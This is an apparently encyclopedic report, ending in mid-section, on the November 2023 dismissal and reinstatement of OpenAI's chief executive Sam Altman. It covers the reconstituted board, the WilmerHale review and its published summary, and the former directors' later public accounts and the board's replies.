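# The aftermath of the OpenAI board crisis: the new board, the WilmerHale review and the former directors' accounts

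## The dismissal, the settlement and the three-person board (November 2023)

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled it dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the directors agreed to reinstate him. As part of the agreement, three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats. A new three-person board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the events. In March 2024, after the review was complete, OpenAI announced that Altman would continue to lead the company. Former and current directors have since disagreed publicly about the dismissal, and several gave sworn testimony for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

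### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human ability across all subjects, benefits all of humanity. The research they planned needed billions of dollars, more than donations would supply, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit. It called this a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could earn returns only up to a limit.

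Before the restructuring of October 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the board of directors governed the charity, the charity wholly owned a company called OpenAI GP LLC, and that company controlled the for-profit business. A majority of the charity's board could therefore decide who ran OpenAI, and shareholders had no vote on who sat on the board.

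Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion by 2023 and was by far the largest investor, had some contractual power over OpenAI. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, went through more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit and found a 2019 memo listing "Major Decisions" that needed approval from investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85% of it at the time, so it could block a merger, a dissolution or a change in OpenAI's structure. GeekWire's account of the list includes nothing about hiring or dismissing the chief executive. Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board, in the words of one of its executives.

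This was deliberate. McCauley, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, testified that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", the Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the same jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board, and that a board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer as an expert witness, but his description of the duty is conventional.

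Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Altman ran the company with Brockman, who was its president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere and held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who also worked at the RAND Corporation. The outside directors needed one insider's vote for a majority, and Sutskever, who had compiled a memo on Altman's conduct, joined them.

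### Five days

The directors told almost nobody in advance that they were dismissing Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and their choice as interim chief executive, heard the evening before. She reached Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, ten to fifteen minutes before Altman learned of it. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023), the board said that after a "deliberative review process" it had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job, but it gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, and several researchers also resigned.

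The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the decision "was not made in response to malfeasance" or to the company's financial or safety practices. Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) attributes a similar clarification to the board. But *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) traces the wording to Lightcap's memo and lists him among the executives pressing the board to resign.

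The weekend's talks stalled over who would sit on the board. The directors had agreed in principle to step down, but they were still vetting possible successors and had not yet resigned. The talks broke down on Sunday night. Murati had sided with Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. Microsoft's lawyers had already prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., by Saturday evening. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that taking on OpenAI's people would have cost about $25 billion, largely to match the pay and unvested shares they stood to lose.

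In an open letter on Monday 20 November, OpenAI staff said they would leave for the Microsoft subsidiary "unless all current board members resign", as quoted in a catalogue of trial exhibits on Hugging Face. *Five days of chaos*, a New York Times report syndicated in the Deccan Herald, says that more than 700 of about 770 employees signed. A week later the usual figure was "more than 95%", which would mean at least 730. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The Times report also says that OpenAI's executives orchestrated the letter, and that the remaining directors were appalled and wondered whether encouraging such a mutiny was legal. If the signatories had left, the board might have kept control of the company, but with almost no staff.

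### What the two sides settled for

OpenAI announced an agreement in principle late on 21 November Pacific time (22 November on the East Coast) and confirmed the arrangements on 29 November. Altman returned as chief executive, Brockman as president and Murati as chief technology officer. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Bret Taylor became chair, and Larry Summers and D'Angelo were the only other members.

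Reports gave two compatible explanations for why D'Angelo stayed on the board. A person familiar with the outgoing directors' thinking told Axios that they kept one seat through D'Angelo. Gizmodo's *Altman Returns to OpenAI. The Board?* attributed his staying to continuity. D'Angelo was the only member of the new board who had heard the case against Altman as a director and voted on it.

Taylor had helped create Google Maps, chaired Twitter's board through the company's $44 billion sale to Musk, and been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, which he left to start an AI company. He wrote that he would "step away" from OpenAI once the transition was done and leave the oversight to colleagues, but three years later OpenAI's *Our structure* still listed him as chair.

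Summers, an economist, had been US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard. He sat on the boards of several technology companies, including the payments firm Block. In *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks 'ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class'*, Confino (2023) also noted that Summers had been a special adviser since 2011 to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI. That is a looser tie than holding shares, but the board might have been expected to discuss it, since its independent directors had made a point of owning no equity.

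Each side gave something up. Confino wrote, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Altman had asked for a board seat and did not get one. Brockman lost his seat, and Altman accepted an independent inquiry. The nonprofit kept control of the company, which 9to5Mac counted among the compromises. The outgoing directors gave up their majority and let their decision to dismiss Altman be reversed without having explained it. They left people who had not taken part in that decision to judge whether it had been right.

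Sources differ on the scope of that inquiry. Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) reports that the outgoing board had secured a commitment to investigate both Altman's conduct and the events leading up to the dismissal. In the messages to staff that OpenAI published on 29 November, Altman and Taylor each promised a review of "recent events". The outgoing directors had wanted an inquiry that would judge Altman's conduct over several years, and a review of events would not necessarily do that.

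In his message, Taylor set the new board three tasks. The first was to recruit a larger and more diverse board, with experience running "from technology to safety to policy". The second was to stabilise the organisation. Taylor included the review in this task and said an independent committee of the board would oversee it. The third was to improve OpenAI's governance so that users, customers, employees and partners could trust the company to last. Altman, in his message, listed the review alongside recruitment and governance as work for all three directors.

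The same messages announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, who could attend its meetings. Nadella had said on 20 November that he wanted changes in governance, and Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, quoted him as saying "Surprises are bad". Fortune (2023), citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft wanted a seat on the larger board that was to follow, though Nadella has said publicly that it did not. Appointing an observer addressed his complaint while conceding little. Microsoft had learned of the dismissal twelve days earlier, only minutes before it was announced, and its representative could now follow the board's discussions.

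### Who picked the directors

The search for new directors began well before the deal. Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday 19 November, investors including Microsoft and Thrive Capital were trying to replace the board and were reviewing candidates, including Taylor. The same day, Chang and colleagues cited several people as saying that Taylor would be on the new board, and reported that Nadella was leading the talks between the factions.

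The best evidence on what followed is a text thread from Tuesday 21 November between Altman, Nadella, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott and, later, its president Brad Smith. Musk's lawyers introduced it at the trial, and GeekWire reported the names after the court released an unredacted copy. Altman asked what the Microsoft executives thought of possible directors. Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". He suggested Bing Gordon, a games industry veteran, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out Gordon's long connection with Amazon. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation, and Smith and Scott suggested several others, mostly people who had run or helped to run large American companies.

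Altman then proposed a board of only Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Taylor would handle the investigation into the firing. Smith replied, "Your future would be decided by Larry", and called Summers smart "but so mercurial" and the plan too risky. He probably expected Summers to hold the deciding vote, since D'Angelo had already voted once to dismiss Altman and Taylor was the investors' preferred candidate. Altman said he would accept the plan given his conversations with Summers ("it's bullshit but i want to save this") and asked whether the others could accept it too. Nadella asked for Summers' phone number.

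The Times reported that Altman's allies had offered the slate, and that the directors, who spent most of Tuesday on video calls and spoke with Nadella several times, wanted people who would check Altman's power and press for an independent investigation. They considered Summers an independent thinker with enough experience to hold his ground. Nobody involved had explained how his name came up.

At the 2026 trial, Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, said that Nadella had been "instrumental" both in Altman's reinstatement and in choosing the new board (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Nadella denied having demanded the reinstatement and said Microsoft had been trying to steady OpenAI. GeekWire reported his testimony that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had begun the discussions, that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because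 of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

Toberoff's word is too strong for the choice of the three directors, at least judging by the texts. None of them was a Microsoft nominee. The American Bazaar reported from the trial that Microsoft had suggested 13 or 14 people and that none was selected at first, though one of them, Desmond-Hellmann, joined in March 2024. Summers was chosen over the objection of Microsoft's president. The exhibits are also a partial record, since Musk's side selected them to support its case. But Nadella's version leaves out Microsoft's leverage. The company had just offered to employ OpenAI's entire staff, so its chief executive's suggestions carried unusual weight. The two people he objected to did not become directors, though it is unknown whether they would have been chosen otherwise.

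Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem, and he said the board needed "the right sort of maturity". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she had worried about the new directors' lack of comparable safety experience. Taylor had promised to recruit directors with expertise in safety as well as technology and policy, but those who would oversee the review were already on the board.

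Altman's part in the selection matters more for that review than Microsoft's does. He proposed the slate to Microsoft knowing that one of its members would run the inquiry into him. On 8 December Taylor announced that he and Summers formed the Special Committee overseeing the review, and that after interviewing several firms they had chosen two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin. Leaving D'Angelo off the committee was easy to defend, because he had taken part in the decision under review, but it meant that both members owed their seats to the deal that had brought Altman back. If they had concluded that the prior board was right, they would have had to reopen that deal in front of employees who had just threatened to quit over Altman's dismissal.

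None of this shows that Taylor and Summers were biased. The outgoing directors had accepted both of them, Altman had no vote on the new board, and outside lawyers were to investigate. Smith's alarm about Summers is also evidence against bias, because it shows that on the day of the deal at least one of Altman's most powerful supporters thought the new board might still decide against him.

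## The WilmerHale review and Altman's return to the board (December 2023 to March 2024)

The Special Committee of Taylor and Summers retained WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, and OpenAI announced on 8 March 2024 that the firm had finished its review. That day OpenAI published a summary of a few hundred words, and Taylor and Altman held a press call. Almost everything the public knows about the lawyers' conclusions comes from that summary and call.

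### The lawyers and their brief

Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, who led the review, were senior partners in WilmerHale's New York office. Sahni had been a federal prosecutor in Manhattan and was about to become the firm's managing partner, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023). The debacle in the title was a congressional hearing on campus antisemitism, held three days before OpenAI announced the firm's appointment. WilmerHale had prepared the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania for the hearing. Both gave narrow, legalistic answers, and one resigned within days, so a successful review would have helped the firm.

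Less than two weeks after the review began, two experts who were not involved in it disagreed about its purpose. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, expected it to help the new board make credible decisions. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said it "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees.

Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that one practical reason companies choose law firms for this work is that attorney-client privilege lets them keep the lawyers' findings confidential. Only the client can waive that privilege, so OpenAI would decide how much outsiders learned.

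In its summary, OpenAI described the review's subject as "the events concerning the November 17, 2023 removal" of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. This was the narrower of the two descriptions circulating when Altman returned. But the lawyers also evaluated management and governance issues that people had brought to the prior board, and others they came across themselves. OpenAI named none of these issues, so it is impossible to tell how much of Altman's earlier conduct the lawyers examined.

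WilmerHale's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews with executives, members of the prior board, its advisers and other witnesses. They reviewed more than 30,000 documents and "evaluated various corporate actions", which OpenAI did not identify. They briefed the Special Committee several times on their progress and conclusions. OpenAI said the committee had given the lawyers the resources and authority they needed, and that many employees had cooperated.

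One person WilmerHale interviewed told the Washington Post that the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. If this single anonymous account is right, employees with complaints about Altman would have had to make them without confidentiality, while working for him, to lawyers hired by a board that had taken office as part of the deal to bring him back.

### What the lawyers found about the dismissal

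WilmerHale's central finding was that "a breakdown in trust between the prior Board and Mr. Altman" led to the events of 17 November. This wording assigns no blame, since Altman could have deceived the directors or they could have misjudged an honest chief executive. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out the same day that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust or how it had led to a dismissal.

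WilmerHale's next finding, the most favourable to the former directors, was that their public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example, so people had speculated about a hidden reason for his dismissal. The lawyers found that the directors had dismissed him for the reason they gave.

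That finding is about what the directors thought. They could have stated their reasons accurately even if they were mistaken about Altman. OpenAI published no finding on whether Altman had in fact been candid with the board.

WilmerHale also found that the directors' decision had not arisen from concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed at which it was developing AI, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. Taylor repeated the point about product safety on the press call. Semafor's *Sam Altman reinstated to OpenAI board* (2024) took this as an attempt to dispel a theory, popular on social media, that the board had fired Altman to stop a dangerous algorithm from getting loose. The finding counts heavily against that theory.

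The finding about the directors' motives is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's safety work, finances and disclosures were in good order. The directors may have been unconcerned about statements to investors because the statements were sound, or because they had never looked into them. The Post reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating at the time whether OpenAI had misled its investors, and the finding could not settle that. Safety and candour are also harder to separate than the list implies. A director who suspects that the chief executive is misinforming the board about safety checks might vote to dismiss him out of distrust, without believing that any product is unsafe. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI nevertheless cited the review against Toner when she made her criticisms public in May 2024.

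WilmerHale criticized the former directors' procedure. It found that the board had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without advance notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry or an opportunity for Altman to address its concerns. These findings are consistent with what other sources report about that week, but they are hard to reconcile with the board's claim in November to have followed a "deliberative review process". WilmerHale called the November statement accurate about the decision and the reasons for it, which falls short of calling it accurate about the process. Still, a hasty procedure does not prove that the decision was wrong, since Altman's answers might have either resolved the directors' concerns or confirmed them.

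WilmerHale found that the directors had believed the dismissal would "mitigate internal management challenges" and had not expected it to destabilise the company. Taylor said on the press call that the review had concluded that the prior board "acted in good faith", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. Those words do not appear in the published summary. Taylor also spoke of a breakdown in trust with both "Sam and Greg", while the summary mentions only Altman.

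### Free to dismiss, not obliged to

The last two findings, given in a single sentence, were that the prior board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, though readers on each side could quote the one they preferred. A board may not dismiss a chief executive for certain reasons, such as reporting a crime, and some conduct may be so bad that keeping him would breach the directors' duties. Nearly all dismissals fall between these extremes, where directors have to use their judgement, and WilmerHale placed this one there too. It published no opinion on whether the board had judged well.

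Much of the coverage overstated the review's finding, which was that the board did not have to fire Altman. Semafor wrote that the investigation had "found no wrongdoing". Gerut wrote that the review had absolved the board but also found that it should not have fired Altman, which is a stronger claim. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) also overstates the finding, but the article's first sentence accurately says that the review had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired".

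WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal does not necessarily mean that it found no lies to the board, although some readers drew that conclusion. They assumed that lying to the board would mandate a chief executive's removal, which is doubtful. OpenAI did not say what standard the lawyers had applied. If the lawyers were asking whether the directors had a legal duty to dismiss Altman, very little conduct would qualify, because the law generally leaves the choice of chief executive to the board. Directors who catch a chief executive in a lie can dismiss him, but they can also reprimand him, limit his powers, or keep him because losing him would do more damage. If the lawyers had a looser standard in mind, such as conduct that no responsible board would tolerate, the finding would be some evidence that they found no grave and repeated lies, but little evidence that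 they found no half-truths.

David Schizer's testimony for Musk at the 2026 trial gives the premise some support. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct. But a board can refuse to accept conduct without dismissing the person responsible, and Schizer was giving an opinion on facts that Molo had supplied.

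So the published wording is compatible with several possibilities. WilmerHale may have found that Altman had been honest with the directors, that he misled them in ways that fell short of its standard, or that the evidence was mixed. It may also never have tried to decide. A finding that he had been honest seems the least likely, because OpenAI would have had a strong reason to publish it, and the summary doesn't mention one.

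The lawyers had heard the accusation. In a joint statement responding to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Board* (Gidman, 2024), Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They did not name Altman or describe an incident, and they wished the new board success in holding OpenAI to its mission. But their words were much stronger than "a breakdown in trust", and OpenAI published nothing about whether WilmerHale had found the accusation true, false or impossible to prove.

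Altman told reporters that he could have handled a dispute with a former board member "with more grace and care", and he apologised for it. Semafor noted that he did not name the person but had fallen out with Toner. He also complained that "people with an agenda" were leaking information to harm the company, and said he was pleased that "this whole thing is over".

### The board's decisions of 8 March

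After reviewing WilmerHale's findings, the Special Committee recommended that the full board endorse the 21 November decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board then expressed its "full confidence" in both men's leadership. OpenAI did not attribute any recommendation to WilmerHale.

WilmerHale had examined why and how the prior board acted, while Taylor and his fellow directors had to decide in March 2024 who should run OpenAI. They knew that nearly all the staff had threatened to leave when the prior board removed Altman, so a director could believe that Altman had misled that board and still vote to keep him.

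Taylor called the conclusion unanimous, which means D'Angelo endorsed the chief executive he had voted to dismiss sixteen weeks earlier. OpenAI did not explain his change of position. The review may have changed his mind, or he may have thought the company would not survive a second attempt to remove Altman.

Altman also rejoined the board, regaining the seat he had gone without in November. Brockman did not. Gerut reported that both men would return as directors, but OpenAI's announcement names only Altman. Three new directors joined with him:

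- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, sat on the board of the drug company Pfizer and had earlier been a director of Facebook.
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony and president of Sony Entertainment, had advised Bill and Hillary Clinton as a lawyer in private practice.
- Fidji Simo was chief executive and chair of the grocery delivery company Instacart. She had previously run the Facebook app.

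This made a board of seven (Semafor counted eight), and Altman was the only member who worked at OpenAI. On paper, he was easier to remove than he had been in November, because any four of the six outside directors could now dismiss him. The outside directors on the previous board had needed the vote of Sutskever, an OpenAI employee.

It was unclear whether these directors would know when to use that power. Taylor had promised to recruit directors with experience in safety. When OpenAI introduced the new members, it cited their experience leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation, and their backgrounds in technology, nonprofits and board governance, but did not mention any expertise in AI safety. With Sutskever and Brockman no longer on the board, Altman was the only director who helped run an AI laboratory, so the others would depend on him and his staff for much of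 what they knew about OpenAI's research. This was a risk because the previous board had complained that he was not candid with it.

The board adopted new corporate governance guidelines and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, though OpenAI's announcement gave no details of either. It also created additional committees, but OpenAI named only the one on mission and strategy. A new whistleblower hotline let employees and contractors report concerns anonymously. This was probably the most useful change, because the prior board had depended on a memo from one of its own members, Sutskever, and the hotline could let staff without his access bring complaints to directors. But it came too late for anyone who had wanted to speak to WilmerHale anonymously. OpenAI did not say whether the lawyers had proposed any of these measures.

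### The unpublished findings

OpenAI released only the summary of the review. The public record still does not settle whether WilmerHale produced a written report, which Bloomberg Law had called a key question when the inquiry began. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald and SHOOTonline, in versions of the same news agency story, wrote that OpenAI "did not release the full report", which implies that one existed. OpenAI referred to WilmerHale's "findings", to the "record" the firm had developed and to briefings of the Special Committee, but never to a written report.

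The court papers do not resolve whether a report existed either. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about Altman's firing (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*). When Musk later asked the court to keep the review out of the trial, his lawyers attached five exhibits: board resolutions, OpenAI's press release, two sets of emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. None of them is a report, but that is only weak evidence that no report existed, since OpenAI could have withheld one as privileged.

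The only briefings OpenAI mentioned were to the Special Committee. If the lawyers gave their conclusions only in those meetings, the remaining directors may have relied on what Taylor and Summers told them, and later directors would have no document to check.

De Bretteville had said in December that publishing the results of an internal investigation is generally not in a company's interest. Publication can expose witnesses and give material to people suing the company. Both concerns applied to OpenAI, which Musk was now suing. But Park had warned in the same article that secrecy would make the company look as though it had something to hide. Companies do sometimes publish such work. For example, the law firm Covington & Burling published a civil rights audit of Starbucks. OpenAI could also have released a longer account with the witnesses' names removed. Neither Semafor nor the Hawaii Tribune-Herald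 reported any explanation from Taylor of why OpenAI did not.

Critics also had reason to question the committee's independence. Taylor had gained his seat through the deal that brought Altman back. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald noted that his start-up, Sierra, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, both ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology. Taylor therefore had a commercial reason to want OpenAI stable while he oversaw an inquiry into its chief executive.

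The summary's content is some evidence against the charge of a whitewash. A committee that only wanted to vindicate Altman would probably not have published findings that the directors who fired him had acted within their discretion and described their reasons accurately. But those findings did Altman little harm, and they gave the former directors less reason to contest the review in public. The summary is reasonably good evidence about the prior board's motives and procedure, where the lawyers' conclusions partly favoured each side. It is almost worthless as evidence of Altman's honesty, because OpenAI published no finding on the subject.

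Musk's lawyers made a similar complaint before the 2026 trial. They argued that OpenAI meant to give the jury a one-sided summary of the review's conclusions while limiting their ability to examine its scope or independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). They feared that jurors would rely on a prominent firm's reputation instead of judging the facts themselves.

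Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed to keep the review out of the trial. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but barred defence witnesses from testifying that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She wrote that letting OpenAI "bolster its position" in that way would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She did not rule on the quality of WilmerHale's work, but OpenAI could not use the review to defend Altman before the jury. The former directors' complaints about him came into the trial through their own testimony.

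## The former directors' public accounts and the board's replies (May 2024)

Toner gave one newspaper interview soon after the dismissal. Fortune (2023) reported on it that December and quoted her as saying the goal had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". She then followed advice to keep quiet during WilmerHale's review. On 26 May 2024, eleven weeks after OpenAI announced its end, she and McCauley published an article in The Economist, and two days later a podcast released a long interview with Toner. Taylor responded to the podcast immediately. On 30 May he and Summers replied in The Economist, and Altman responded in a conference interview the same day.

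### One company's case against self-governance

Toner and McCauley had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's structure, with a charity in control of a company, could be a model for developing AI responsibly, but they concluded in their article that it had failed. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reported that the two stood by the dismissal because the board had a duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission". They argued that self-governance, in which a company's own directors and rules restrain it, "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they wanted governments to regulate AI companies instead.

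Their argument depends on OpenAI being the most favourable case. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes them as writing that if any AI company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. Its directors answered to a mission, and its shareholders could not vote them out. If that arrangement failed, an ordinary company's board would probably do no better. This is a reasonable way to argue from a single example, and the word "reliably" keeps the claim modest, since one failure is enough to show that a safeguard can fail.

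The example supports the claim only to the extent that profit caused the failure. Money mattered, because Microsoft had offered to hire the whole staff and some employees were about to sell shares. But the directors had also dismissed a popular chief executive without producing any evidence. A board with the same structure and a better explanation might have survived, and one case is not enough to determine how much of the failure was due to the structure and how much to the people.

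The article's general claim is also separate from its charges against Altman. Toner and McCauley wrote of "a toxic culture of lying" and of psychologically abusive behaviour. Even if those charges were all false, OpenAI's directors would still have been unable to enforce their most important decision against people with money at stake. A sceptic could accept every charge and still argue that the case for replacing OpenAI's chief executive was stronger than the case for a new law.

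Toner and McCauley also pointed out that since they left, Altman had rejoined the board and senior safety staff were leaving. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the "superalignment" team that studied the long-term risks of AI, had both resigned in mid-May. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI then disbanded the team. His complaint supports the general claim better than Altman's dismissal does, because it concerned how the company divided its resources between safety and products. Altman replied that moving the team's work closer to OpenAI's other research would help, and that people should judge the company by the safety of the models it had released.

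Even if self-governance fails, governments may not do better, and Toner acknowledged the difficulty. In her podcast interview she said that AI changes quickly, that experts disagree about where it is going, and that a typical Senate staffer might cover it along with trade, agriculture and veterans' affairs. She most favored policies that would give governments more information, such as President Biden's October 2023 order requiring developers of especially advanced systems to report on them. She said that as a director she had lacked a source of information that did not depend on the chief executive's goodwill, and these policies would give governments such a source.

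Expertise and politics have both moved little in her direction. An August 2026 piece in Fortune (2026) argued that most expertise in frontier AI safety is still inside the companies, and that outsiders should verify the companies' systems much as auditors check accounts. Rishi Sunak, who convened the first AI safety summit in 2023 as British prime minister, told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate".

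In May 2024, both sides supported regulation in principle but disagreed about Altman. Taylor and Summers wrote that they too wanted effective regulation, and that Altman had "implored" lawmakers to provide it. They did not concede that OpenAI's self-governance had failed, and they mentioned the new safety committee the board had announced that week.

### What the directors say Altman kept from them

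In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner said that for years Altman had made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said she could not share every example.

The programme sent Altman a transcript and invited him to comment. Taylor, who chaired the board responsible for supervising Altman, replied. He said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues", listed the concerns that WilmerHale had ruled out as reasons for the dismissal, and recalled that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. He did not dispute any of her examples. Two days later, he and Summers wrote more bluntly, "We do not accept the claims", as quoted in Benzinga's *Larry Summers, Bret Taylor Defend Sam Altman As 'Highly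 Forthcoming'*.

Toner's best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said that nobody had told the board in advance and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She must have meant the outside directors, since Altman and Brockman also sat on the board. In their reply, covered in detail in Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024), Taylor and Summers described ChatGPT as a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months. This description offers a reason why the directors might not have needed notice, but does not contradict Toner's claim that they received none.

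Altman came closer to a denial. The journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him about the Twitter story over a video link at a conference in Geneva. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024) shows that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection but declined to refute her line by line. He said ChatGPT had been a "low-key research preview" and OpenAI had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan". He immediately mentioned GPT-4, which had finished training by the time ChatGPT launched, and a plan to release it gradually. If this was the plan he had discussed with the board, the directors could have known about GPT-4 and still have learned of ChatGPT from Twitter.

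There is good evidence that OpenAI expected little of ChatGPT's launch. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical online review, quotes The Atlantic's report that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise ChatGPT was out. Staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the company, argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the board should still have known it was coming, because GPT-3.5 had been a tool for programmers, while ChatGPT was a consumer product with touches that made it seem human. He is right that an old model can make a new product. Still, Toner did not claim that Altman had broken any rule about announcing launches to the board. Her example is better evidence that the outside directors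 were poorly informed than that Altman was dishonest.

Axios (2024) had reported in February that Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which was launched in late 2021 to invest in other AI companies. Neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit owned it. By May 2023 the fund had $175 million in commitments, and its outside investors included Microsoft. An OpenAI spokesperson said that putting the fund in Altman's name was the easiest way to start quickly, and that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary.

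Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund lasted more than two years. According to NDTV, he raised the money and made investment decisions. A regulatory filing of 29 March 2024, three weeks after he rejoined the board, showed that he no longer owned or controlled the fund. Ian Hathaway, one of its partners, took over. Quartz reported OpenAI as saying that the arrangement had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

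Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while constantly presenting himself as an independent director with "no financial interest in the company". Taylor did not mention the fund in his statement, and Altman disagreed with Toner only in general terms, so it is unclear whether he disputed this point. It is also unclear what he had claimed about his financial interest. *An evaluation* found no public statement in which he said he had none. The closest was his 2023 Senate testimony: "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Marcus took this as more or less a denial of any substantial interest, though Altman had literally denied only holding equity. Toner may have been thinking of remarks in board meetings, which outsiders cannot check.

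If OpenAI's explanation is true, Altman was not enriching himself through the fund, but that does not explain why he didn't tell the board about it. Directors deciding whether he was independent needed to know that he controlled an investment fund bearing the company's name, and they would reasonably have wanted to check for themselves whether he profited from it.

Toner gave the least detail about her most serious example. She said that on "multiple occasions" Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She named no process, date or document, and "inaccurate" could mean either that he lied or that he was mistaken. Taylor's reply about the directors' motives did not address whether the information was accurate, and neither did Altman. In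 May 2024 the public had only her word for it, though the former directors returned to the subject under oath for the 2026 trial.

### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Toner and two co-authors published a paper on how AI companies can show that they take safety seriously. They contrasted the release of ChatGPT with the restraint of Anthropic, a rival that had held back its own chatbot until another company had released a similar one. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in *An evaluation*, reported that Altman told Toner she had harmed OpenAI by criticising it so publicly.

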